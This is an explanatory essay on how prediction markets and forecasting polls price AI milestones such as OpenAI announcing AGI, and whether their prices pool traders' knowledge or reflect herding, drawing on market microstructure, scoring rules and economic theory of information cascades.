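# Do markets on AI milestones pool information or amplify herding?

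## Which markets price AI milestones, and how their numbers are read

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so they can read the price as a rough probability. Several of these markets now list contracts on artificial intelligence (AI), such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month, whether an AI system will win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and when a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Forecasting polls, which are sites or surveys that combine people's stated probabilities without trading, ask many of the same questions. Journalists, investors and AI researchers cite the resulting odds and dates as evidence of how soon AI will reach each milestone. That evidence is stronger if a price combines what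 many people separately know than if it mostly comes from traders who copy one another and react to the same headlines.

Kalshi, a real-money exchange under US federal regulation, has a contract on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will achieve AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page that offers the contract inside a cryptocurrency wallet, showed three deadlines in April 2026: 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. A buyer of the last contract paid roughly 44 cents and would receive $1 if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI, and nothing otherwise. The rules name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, so the 44% refers to OpenAI's announcement, which could come well before or well after others would call its systems AGI.

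A set of contracts like this one, which ask the same question with different deadlines, forms a deadline ladder. Subtracting the price for one deadline from the price for the next gives the odds of an announcement between them. The prices imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027, an 18% chance during 2028 or 2029, and a 56% chance of no announcement by the end of the decade. These figures come from the prices at which people were willing to trade that day, not from anyone at Kalshi.

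### How trading produces a price

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large real-money platforms, post offers in an order book, a running list of the prices at which people will buy or sell and how many shares they want to trade. A trade happens when someone accepts an offer. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the difference between them.

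Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* concerns a company's stock-market debut rather than a technical milestone, but it shows how share prices are converted into a probability. In early November 2026, a Yes share in the range of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a No share cost 37.3 cents. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so a No price of 37.3 cents means that somebody was bidding 62.7 cents for Yes. The headline probability was 65.5%, the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, though no trade may ever have happened at that price. Elsewhere the same page gave the odds as 68%, which is the cost of buying Yes, and as 62.8%, which is close to the bid. All three are defensible readings of the same order book. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting poll Metaculus, describes the midpoint as the usual convention.

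The spread is also a reason not to take the smaller percentages too literally. Exactly one of that market's eight outcomes had to come true, so buying one Yes share in each would have cost $1.14 for a certain payment of $1.

A handful of people can set the price of a thinly traded contract. In June 2026, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, recorded a contract on whether an AI would win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had drawn 99 traders and about $6,000 of volume since it opened. Its liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much, was $1,596. Yes traded at 82 cents, which implies a probability of 82%. For practical purposes, that week's figure reflected one account's standing offer and a few small purchases against it. The account had taken the No side of seven of the week's eight trades, always at 18 cents, and had spent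 about $13 in all. Nine days before the recorded price, Yes had traded at 70 cents. The next day someone bought about $31 worth at 81 cents, and the displayed probability was eleven points higher.

Contracts on short races between companies draw far more money. Struct showed $1.85 million of volume on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026, and The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the release of one OpenAI model. However, volume counts a dollar each time it changes hands, and it does not measure how many people traded.

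Kalshi's professional market makers must keep prices posted, and a Kalshi filing with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sets out a rule that raises their position thresholds so that they can do this. Their offers make trading easier for others. But on a contract with little other activity, the midpoint may come from a market maker's pricing formula rather than from anyone with a view about AI.

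### What each platform rewards

A trader on a real-money exchange earns money only by disagreeing with the price and being right. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event is 75% likely, each share has an expected profit of 15 cents. A trader who thinks 60% is about right has nothing to gain and stays out, so the market doesn't record that agreement. Similar prices on two exchanges also do not amount to two independent opinions, because anyone can buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one, and that alone pulls the prices together. When The Information compared Kalshi and Polymarket, prices on both implied a chance of between 11% and 15% that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

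Manifold is a play-money market where users trade in a virtual currency called mana (Ṁ), which the site awards for taking part and for predicting well. Users write most of the questions, and each purchase of Yes or No shares shifts the displayed probability. Traders risk some standing on the site but no real money. This weakens their incentive to research a question, though it also lets them trade on questions that no regulated exchange would list. Settlement can be informal. For example, a moderator tied the outcome of *Will we get AGI before 2028?* to a separate Manifold market on the year of AGI. If that market settles as No, this one will too, but a Yes would only prompt a closer look.

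Metaculus is a forecasting poll. Its users enter a probability, or a spread of dates for a "when" question, and earn points for accuracy once the question resolves. The site combines their entries into a community forecast, the figure that newspapers usually quote. Unlike a market, Metaculus records agreement, since a forecaster who thinks the current figure is right can enter it. But a user who copies the community forecast will be about as accurate as the community without having learned anything, whereas a trader who buys at the market price with no information of their own should expect to gain nothing before fees.

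Commercial platforms make most of their money on topics other than AI. The Asterisk analysis found that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume came from sports. It also counted dozens of real-money markets on which lab would have the top model on a given date. These had $25 million in volume, but the analysis concluded that their quality was too poor to help anyone make decisions. Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts, for instance, settle on Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes rather than models' scores on tasks.

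### Aggregation, herding and the same price move

Information aggregation combines many people's separate knowledge into one price or forecast. Herding means following other people's actions, or the current price, instead of one's own information. Readers cannot tell the two apart from a chart of prices.

Polymarket ran a real-money contract on the best AI model of October 2026. 吳 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, gives the odds in the middle of that month as 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and under 1% for OpenAI. Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. The rise may have reflected real findings, if a number of traders tried the new models, compared them with the rivals on whatever the contract's rules would measure, and each bought a little. Or it may have been herding, if a few people bought on the headline and others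 bought because the price was rising. Because the price would be 3.5% either way, an observer could tell which happened only by knowing who the traders were, what they knew, and the record of many similar moves.

Kalshi has a market on which company's model will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten, on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that the bid for Anthropic stood near 60 cents in late August. A panel of eight experts, asked the same question, gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine listed contracts would pay zero.

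Both groups could see the same public table, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. The traders may have known something that the panel did not, or they may equally have bought whichever company was leading with four months still to go. The outcome on 31 December will not show which, because either result is compatible with both a 60% forecast and a 35% forecast. Judging a source of probabilities requires many resolved questions and a rule for scoring the forecasts.

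### Calibration and scores

The simplest check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An analyst groups resolved questions by probability and checks, for example, whether about 70% of the events in the 70% group occurred. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reports such a test of Manifold's play-money markets by Vincent Luczkow, and argues from it that the markets are very accurate.

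Calibration alone is a weak test, so analysts also score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

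Suppose ten milestone questions resolve and eight of the milestones happened. Four forecasters would have scored as follows, on average per question:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% on all ten | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 99% on all ten | 0.20 | −0.93 |
| 90% on the eight that happened, 40% on the two that did not | 0.04 | −0.19 |

The forecaster who said 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish the two milestones that failed from the rest. The last forecaster is less well calibrated, since everything given 90% happened and nothing given 40% did, but scores far better because the forecasts separate the milestones that happened from those that didn't. The forecaster who said 99% beats a coin-flipper on the Brier score but comes last on the log score, which penalizes near-certainty much more heavily when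 the event fails to occur. The log score is probably more useful for planning for rare, severe outcomes.

Neither score means much in isolation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, and that we can rank forecasters only by comparing them on the same questions. None of the AGI questions below has resolved Yes, so nobody can score the forecasts on them, and any trust in those forecasts has to come from the record on other questions.

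### The main questions

The figures below change daily, so each is dated, except for some Metaculus figures that come from a listing made at some point between late July and late October 2026. For "when" questions, the brackets show the range covering the middle half of the combined forecast, with a quarter of the probability earlier and a quarter later. The closing date of the oldest question comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Two more entries come from Manifold's *AGI When?* and *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, and the entry on prize problems in mathematics comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

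| Question | Platform and type | Figure | Participation | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system announced | Metaculus, poll | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | about 1,800 forecasters | 1 Jan 2200 |
| First general AI system announced | Metaculus, poll | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | about 1,900 forecasters | no deadline in the question |
| Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | Metaculus, poll | 28.1 (8.45 – 117) | 357 forecasters | no deadline in the question |
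| Highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, before 2027 | Metaculus, poll | 96.5 (94.4 – 98.3) | 755 forecasters | end of 2026 |
| AI independently solves a Millennium Prize Problem, with journal publication | Metaculus, poll | Dec 2035 (before 2030 – Aug 2045), June 2026 | 17 forecasters | 1 Jan 2070 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi via Solflare, real money | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030, April 2026 | not shown | end of 2026, 2027 and 2029 |
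| Company leading LiveBench coding | Kalshi via 商傳媒, real money | Anthropic near 60¢, August 2026 | not reported | 31 Dec 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the 2026 mathematics olympiad | Polymarket via Struct, real money | 82¢, June 2026 | 99 traders, about $6,000 | 31 Dec 2026 |
| Year an AI passes a demanding Turing test | Manifold, play money | 2046 "expected", May 2026 | about 1,100 traders, Ṁ1.1m | 2050 |
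| AGI before 2028 | Manifold, play money | 15%, December 2025 | 278 traders, Ṁ140,000 | start of 2028 |
| AGI by 2030 | Manifold, play money | 50%, May 2026 | 10 traders, Ṁ291 | end of 2029 |

These rows measure different things. Metaculus displays a median, the date with half the probability on each side, while Manifold's "expected" year is an average, which a minority of bets on very late dates can make years later. The definitions differ too. For example, Metaculus's general AI system has to pass a robotics test, while OpenAI's announcement does not depend on any test.

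Participation varies by a factor of a hundred or more. The Manifold contract on AGI by 2030 has almost no participants, and since many Manifold markets open at 50%, its even odds may be little more than the starting price. Polls can also have few participants. In June 2026 Metaculus showed a 70% chance, based on forecasts from nine people, that the two largest AI laboratories would together reach annual revenue of $1 trillion in 2030. Large counts can overstate current participation, since a total of 1,800 on a question that opened in January 2020 includes people who last looked at it years ago.

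The prize-problem question shows how poor a forecast from few people can be. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters collectively gave a 26.5% chance of a qualifying solution before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The question may stay open a while longer because of its conditions on independence and journal publication, but the median was badly out of date within three months.

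Bond yields and share prices are less direct evidence of when investors expect AI milestones. Some economists argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting expected inflation) would already be higher. Far more money is invested in bonds and shares than in any contract in the table. But their payouts aren't tied to a specific milestone, so a reader has to infer a date using a model of saving, growth and profits, and any error in the model affects the inferred date.

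## Theory: how a price can combine what many people know

The idea that a price can combine scattered knowledge is older than prediction markets. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) used it to argue against central planning. In Hayek's view, an economy depends heavily on knowledge of local circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle or a ship about to sail half empty. No planning office could collect all of this knowledge, but prices let people use it anyway. When a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less, without needing to know which happened.

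Supporters of prediction markets apply the same reasoning to forecasts. Many people hold a small piece of evidence about how soon AI will reach a milestone. A contractor may know when a data center will get its power, and a business customer may have tried a model before its release. A contract gives each of them a reason to trade on what they know. However, Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. Much of the evidence about AI milestones is scientific and is held by a few laboratories. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for predicting when a product will ship, which many suppliers and customers know something about, than for predicting whether a new research method will work.

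### Learning from the price

Hayek gave no formal model of how knowledge gets into a price. Economists later supplied one by assuming rational expectations, meaning that traders draw correct conclusions from both the price and their own information. A trader who sees a contract rise without public news infers that somebody else has good news and raises their own estimate. Grossman showed in 1976 that an equilibrium price can combine the information that different traders hold, as Ostrovsky (2012) recounts in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*.

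A price that pools information can be more extreme than the average opinion. Suppose two traders both start at 50% on whether a laboratory will release a model by June, and each then finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that would justify 70% by itself. Their average opinion is 70%. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. A price that pooled what both traders know would therefore be about 84 cents.

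Grossman assumed that each trader was too small to affect the price. That is unrealistic for a contract with 99 traders, like the one on the 2026 mathematics olympiad. Someone with good information can move the price in such a market, and may prefer to trade slowly to avoid revealing it. Ostrovsky asked whether information still reaches the price when a few such traders each know only part of the answer.

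One version of Ostrovsky's model uses economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule. An automated market maker posts an opening probability. Traders take turns changing it, and each receives the score of their own number minus the score of the number they replaced. With the Brier score, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 if the event happens, because the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain 0.04 from this move, more than they would expect from any other number. The market's operator expects to lose money, up to a limit known in advance.

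The proof tracks the beliefs of an outsider who sees only the sequence of posted probabilities. These beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while both outcomes still look possible. For a broad class of contracts, which Ostrovsky calls separable, at least one trader then has information showing that the posted probability is wrong and could profit by changing it, however late in the trading. Traders who maximize profit would do so, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The price must therefore converge, as the close of trading approaches, on the value that everyone's combined information implies. Ostrovsky proves the same result for a market without a subsidy, where the profits come from people who place orders at random.

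Separable contracts include any that pay out in exactly one state of the world, and any whose payoff rises with the sum of the traders' separate signals. A milestone that arrives once computing power, data and better methods add up to enough would fit if each trader knew about one of the three. But some yes/no contracts are not separable. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two laboratories make the same choice this month, either both releasing a model or both holding back. One trader knows the first laboratory's choice, another knows the second's, and all four combinations are equally likely. The traders could work out the answer by combining what they know, but each alone still sees a 50% chance, so neither has a reason to trade and the price stays at 50 cents. Exact failures of this kind are probably rare, since in the scoring-rule version even slightly unequal odds are usually enough to move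 the price, at least if traders don't randomize.

Ostrovsky also assumes that traders all start from the same probabilities and can put a single number on every uncertainty, which is harder to accept for AI. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that pooling can fail even for separable contracts if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike betting at unknown odds. How much information gets into the price then depends partly on the market maker's starting price, and an experiment with prediction markets supported this. Questions about AGI probably attract many such traders, so opening at 50%, as many Manifold markets do, may affect how much information gets into their prices.

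The theorem also concerns only the information of people who trade. What a laboratory's staff know about an unreleased model affects the price only if they, or someone who learned it from them, trade.

### Whose beliefs the price averages

Real traders may not draw all these inferences from one another's trades. In a simpler model, everyone keeps their own opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive the price in this case for traders with log utility, a standard assumption about risk under which a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to a person however rich they are. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q and faces a price p will want to buy y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)] contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. The market clears when these amounts add up to zero, which happens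 when p equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

For example, three traders believe that the probability of a milestone is 10%, 30% and 80%, and they have $1, $1 and $8. The weighted average is (0.1 + 0.3 + 6.4) / 10, or 68%. At that price the two poorer traders sell exactly as many contracts as the richest one buys:

| Belief | Wealth | Trade at 68¢ | Money at risk | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it does not |
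|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | sells 2.67 | $0.85 | $0.15 | $2.81 |
| 30% | $1 | sells 1.75 | $0.56 | $0.44 | $2.19 |
| 80% | $8 | buys 4.41 | $3.00 | $9.41 | $5.00 |

The unweighted mean of the three beliefs is 40%, and a forecasting poll that displayed the median would show 30%. But the market price is 68 cents because the one confident trader is rich.

Whether this is a fault depends on how that trader became rich. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that if accurate traders accumulate money, a wealth-weighted average may predict better than an equal one. In the last two columns of the table, the milestone doesn't happen, the confident trader loses $3, and a second contract would trade at about 49 cents if all three traders held the same beliefs as before. This correction needs many resolved contracts on similar questions, and too few AGI contracts have resolved so far. Most trading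 on Kalshi is on sports, so a large balance there is more likely to come from sports bets than from insight into AI.

Readers of the price can't easily see these weights. *Prediction Laundering* (Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on four months of observing Polymarket and on interviews and walkthroughs with 27 people. It argues that the site presents prices moved by large accounts as if they were the consensus of a crowd. The study is qualitative and does not measure how concentrated the money is, so it doesn't show how much any particular price depends on a few accounts.

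If traders are more or less cautious than log utility assumes, the price moves away from the weighted mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that the gap is typically within one percentage point when beliefs are spread over a range of ten points. It grows when opinions are more scattered and when the price is near $0 or $1. They checked this against a contest in which an average of 1,320 people per game gave probabilities for American football results, and found that real-money prices were close to the average belief. They also checked a survey on whether a share fund would rise by at least 10% within a year. Answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the model's predicted price depended heavily on the assumed attitude to risk. This survey is a closer parallel to AI than the football contest, since opinions on when AGI will arrive are probably at least as scattered.

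*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) shows that a price can be far from traders' mean belief if the traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Such traders put their whole budget on whichever side looks better. At a price of 20 cents, a dollar buys five Yes shares or 1.25 No shares, so the two sides balance only if one-fifth of the traders put the chance above 20% and four-fifths put it below. The price then shows what share of traders is on each side, but very little about how far their beliefs are from the price. If the four-fifths are sure that the event won't happen and the others believe the chance is barely above 20%, the mean belief is about 4%. If the four-fifths believe the chance is just under 20% and the others are certain that the event will happen, the mean is about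 36%.

A price of p is compatible with any mean belief between p² and 2p − p². For Kalshi's 44-cent contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, that range is 19% to 69%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that this is the worst case, since real traders seldom stake everything they have on a small disagreement. Manski accepted the log-utility result in a postscript and concluded that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. The Marginal Revolution post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that supporters claim that the price predicts well, not that it is the mean belief, and that Manski had not proposed a better way of combining people's information. That is a fair answer for elections, where anyone can check past prices against results. It is weaker for AGI, which has no such record, and a reader may reasonably want to know at least whose opinion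 the price represents.

In Manski's model, if all traders copy the price by moving their beliefs part of the way toward it, the price stays the same because nobody switches between buying and selling. The opinions behind it are now closer together, though. With log utility, a trader who moves halfway to the price trades half as much, so their original belief gets half as much weight in the price. The price therefore gives more weight to people who hold on to their own view, whether because they know more or because they are stubborn.

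### Who pays for the research

If a price already contained everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn money by finding things out. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Traders can pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's future return, or they can look only at its price. Because supply also changes randomly, traders who haven't paid can't tell whether the price rose on good news or because less of the asset was on offer. More traders pay for information until its advantage only just covers its cost.

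Without the random changes, no equilibrium exists. If some traders paid for research, the price would reveal what they had learned, and each would do better to stop paying. If nobody paid, someone would gain by starting. A market price can therefore be informative, but it can never fully reflect costly research.

In this model, cheaper information makes the price more informative. Extra noise leaves the price exactly as informative as before, because it makes research more profitable and so draws in just enough additional researchers to offset the noise. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one convenient set of assumptions about risk and probability, so the results are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

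For AI milestones, the cost of information varies widely. Public benchmark scores cost almost nothing, so prices should reflect them well. An outsider would have to spend a great deal to learn how an unreleased model performs, and the possible winnings are often tiny. Even if a trader had spent $6,000, the olympiad contract's entire volume, on Yes at 82 cents and been right, the profit would have been only about $1,300. Laboratory staff already have the information for free, so if they could trade, much of it would probably end up in the price under Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

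Grossman and Stiglitz found that trade also dries up when the price reveals nearly everything, because traders then hold much the same beliefs. Low volume in an AI contract could mean that traders agree, or that nobody has found the question worth researching. With $6,000 at stake, the latter seems more likely.

### Why anyone takes the other side

Someone must also be willing to lose to the informed traders. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information gives people no reason to trade. One condition is that earlier trading has left nobody with a reason to swap risks. Another is that traders agree on how likely each signal would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not, though they may start from different probabilities for the event itself. Finally, it must be common knowledge that every party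 accepts the trade, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Their example is a $1 bet at even odds between two traders. A wins if an event happens and B wins if it doesn't. A hidden signal takes one of five values, and each trader learns only part of it:

| Signal | Chance of this signal and the event | Chance of this signal and no event | What A learns | What B learns |
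|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. A knows it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. B knows it is 2 or 3 and also calculates two-thirds. If neither thinks further, they bet.

Now suppose each trader considers what the other's acceptance implies. B would refuse after seeing a 1, because the event is then 80% likely. So if A has seen "1 or 2" and B accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for A, and A should refuse. By the same reasoning, B should refuse after seeing "4 or 5". Both would then accept only if the signal is 3, when the chances are even. Traders who dislike risk even slightly would decline that bet too, so no bet takes place.

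Since people do trade on AI contracts, at least one of the conditions must fail. Some traders may be hedging. A company that would lose business if a rival announced AGI could buy Yes as insurance, although contracts this small would insure very little. Others bet for entertainment, and they probably account for much of the money on monthly races for the best model. A sponsor can pay for the trading, as the market maker does in Ostrovsky's scoring rule. Contracts with distant deadlines lose some of these traders. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of someone who values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents. The expected gain is 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money would earn more in bonds.

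People who trade on AI may also disagree about how to interpret evidence. Milgrom and Stokey show that if nobody had a reason to trade beforehand, public news leads to trade only when people differ on how strongly it favors one outcome over another. Such differences are common with AI. For example, people disagree about whether a record test score is a step toward AGI or only shows that the model is good at tests. Heavy trading after such an announcement is therefore weak evidence that anyone had private information, and the new price is closer to a wealth-weighted average of traders' opinions about what the score means.

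Milgrom and Stokey also found that when markets reopen after traders receive private signals, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own signal. Traders who see the price change lose nothing by ignoring their private information, because the change already reflects it. To an observer, this would look much like herding. Following the price is sensible in the model only because prices there move only in response to information. In a thin market, though, an uninformed purchase of $31 can also move the price.

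## Theory: how traders come to follow one another

Milgrom and Stokey's traders could safely follow the price because only information moved it. When people copy one another's choices instead, the group can settle on the wrong answer even if each person reasons correctly. In what economists call an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own information and copies the people before them, so later choices reveal nothing new. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard example. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year and called the result herd behavior.

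### A cascade, step by step

Suppose commentators announce, one after another, whether they expect a laboratory to release a model by June. Before anyone gets a tip, a release by then is as likely as not. Each commentator has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, hears the earlier answers but not the tips behind them, and wants only to answer correctly. Anyone who finds both answers equally likely flips a coin.

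Ann speaks first and repeats her tip. If she says yes, Bob knows that her tip was favorable. He also says yes if his own tip is favorable. If it is unfavorable, the two tips cancel out and he flips a coin.

Carol then hears two yeses. Ann's tip was certainly favorable and Bob's probably was. Two yeses come up 59.5% of the time when the release is going to happen and 19.5% of the time when it isn't, so Carol puts the chance of a release at about 75%. An unfavorable tip of her own would lower that to 57%, still above half, so she says yes whatever her tip is. The next speaker therefore learns nothing from Carol's answer, is in the same position, and also says yes, as does everyone after that. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have inferred that their tips cancel out, and the process would have started again with her.

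The chance that a crowd is still undecided falls to about 0.04% after ten people. If each tip is right with probability p, the crowd ends up in the correct cascade with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is 75% when p is 0.7. Ann alone would have been right 70% of the time, so any number of further speakers adds only about five percentage points. A majority vote on the private tips of 101 such people would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

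The crowd does badly because people see only one another's actions, not the tips behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that if people could see the tips, evidence would keep accumulating and everyone would eventually choose correctly. The survey mentions a real case in which patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down.

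Cascades are also fragile, because a crowd of a million may be relying on two people's tips. Suppose an unfavorable public report comes out, and such reports are right only 60% of the time. The report lowers the chance of a release from 75% to 67%, and an unfavorable private tip then lowers it to 47%. People with unfavorable tips start saying no, so their answers carry information again. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public news helps when each signal is right 75% of the time. Without any, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. AI companies and testers publish results almost every week, so a mistaken cascade about which model is best probably wouldn't last long. A mistaken cascade about AGI could last much longer, because people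 disagree about what each result implies.

The cascade also requires people to choose from only a few options. On a forecasting poll like Metaculus, Ann would enter 70% or 30% depending on her tip, and Bob, after seeing her 70%, would enter 84% or 50% depending on his. Later forecasters could then work out Bob's tip from his number. The 1992 paper notes that when people can choose from a continuous range, their behavior generally converges on the right choice. A pure cascade is therefore more likely among pundits who say only whether AGI will arrive by 2030 than among forecasters who enter exact probabilities, provided the forecasters enter what they believe.

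### What changes when the price moves

The main objection to applying this story to markets is that each purchase in a market raises the price for the next buyer, whereas Carol could say yes on the same terms as Ann. Suppose the same three people trade a contract that pays $1 if the release happens, and the price always equals the probability implied by the earlier trades. It opens at 50 cents. Ann has a favorable tip and buys, which raises the price to 70 cents. If Bob's tip is unfavorable, he puts the chance at 50% and sells. If it is favorable, he puts the chance at 84% and buys, which raises the price to 84 cents. If Carol then gets an unfavorable tip, she puts the chance at 70%, so she sells, though she would have said yes in the first version. Every trade reveals the trader's tip, so the cascade never starts.

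Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed more generally that price adjustments prevent herding when traders have private information about only one thing, namely how a piece of news affects an asset's value. Traders of a contract with an active order book and one simple question therefore have much less reason to copy one another than commentators do.

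However, real traders also pay to trade. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation had a bid of 62.7 cents and an ask of 68.3, so somebody whose private evidence moved their estimate from 64% to 67% had no profitable trade, and that evidence did not affect the price. Many traders could hold such evidence at once. *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Park and Sabourian, 2011) describes a model by Lee in which fixed trading costs keep people out of a market for a while, until they enter all at once and the price jumps. It also describes a model by Cipriani and Guarino in which traders also get some private benefit from trading. As their estimates approach the market's, this benefit comes to outweigh what they know, and the price stops gaining information. People who bet on their favorite AI company for fun may have a similar effect.

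### The uncertainties that bring herding back

Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns if people are unsure whether any news exists. Suppose a contract on a laboratory's next model has had a run of buyers. Some traders know that the laboratory has just finished an important test but have only a rough idea of the result. They read the purchases as a sign that others have seen good results, and put the chance of success at 80%. The market maker doesn't know about the test, suspects that the buying is random, and has raised the price only to 55 cents. An informed trader whose own tip is unfavorable and 70% reliable still puts the chance at 63%, and buys. This is herding in the strict sense, because the trader would have sold without the earlier purchases.

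This herding need not distort the price much, because the market maker discounts trades that may be copies. Avery and Zemsky then added uncertainty about the quality of traders' information, which allowed purchases by poorly informed traders to raise the price a lot. But Park and Sabourian note that large price swings during herding were extremely unlikely in Avery and Zemsky's example.

Park and Sabourian argue that herding is more common than this result suggests. If an asset has only two possible values, its price always stays between the estimates of traders with good news and those with bad news, so nobody herds. With three or more values, traders can herd if their information makes extreme outcomes more likely than moderate ones.

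Suppose a contract pays $1 if a laboratory announces AGI early, 50 cents if in a middle period, and nothing if late. All three outcomes are equally likely at first. A trader hears that the laboratory has staked its whole budget on an untested method, which suggests either a quick success or a long delay. The trader had a 50% chance of hearing this if the announcement was going to come early, 20% if in the middle period, and 60% if late.

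| Belief | Late (pays 0) | Middle (pays 50¢) | Early (pays $1) | Value of contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50¢ |
| Trader, at the start | 46% | 15% | 38% | 46¢, so sells |
| Market, after many purchases | 10% | 45% | 45% | 67.5¢ |
| Trader, after many purchases | 16% | 24% | 60% | 72¢, so buys |

The trader would have sold at 50 cents but buys at 67.5. This is rational, and the trader is still using the tip. Once other people's purchases have made a late date unlikely, the tip is mainly evidence for an early announcement over one in the middle period. While traders are herding, each trade moves the price more than it would if they could not watch one another, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens. Further buying gives these traders no reason to stop, so the herding sustains itself. In the long run the price still converges on the truth.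 Park and Sabourian's proof requires enough people who trade at random, because without them that gap might be too wide for the trader to act. In a laboratory market, *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (2016) found that the participants who in theory should herd were a significant source of the herding.

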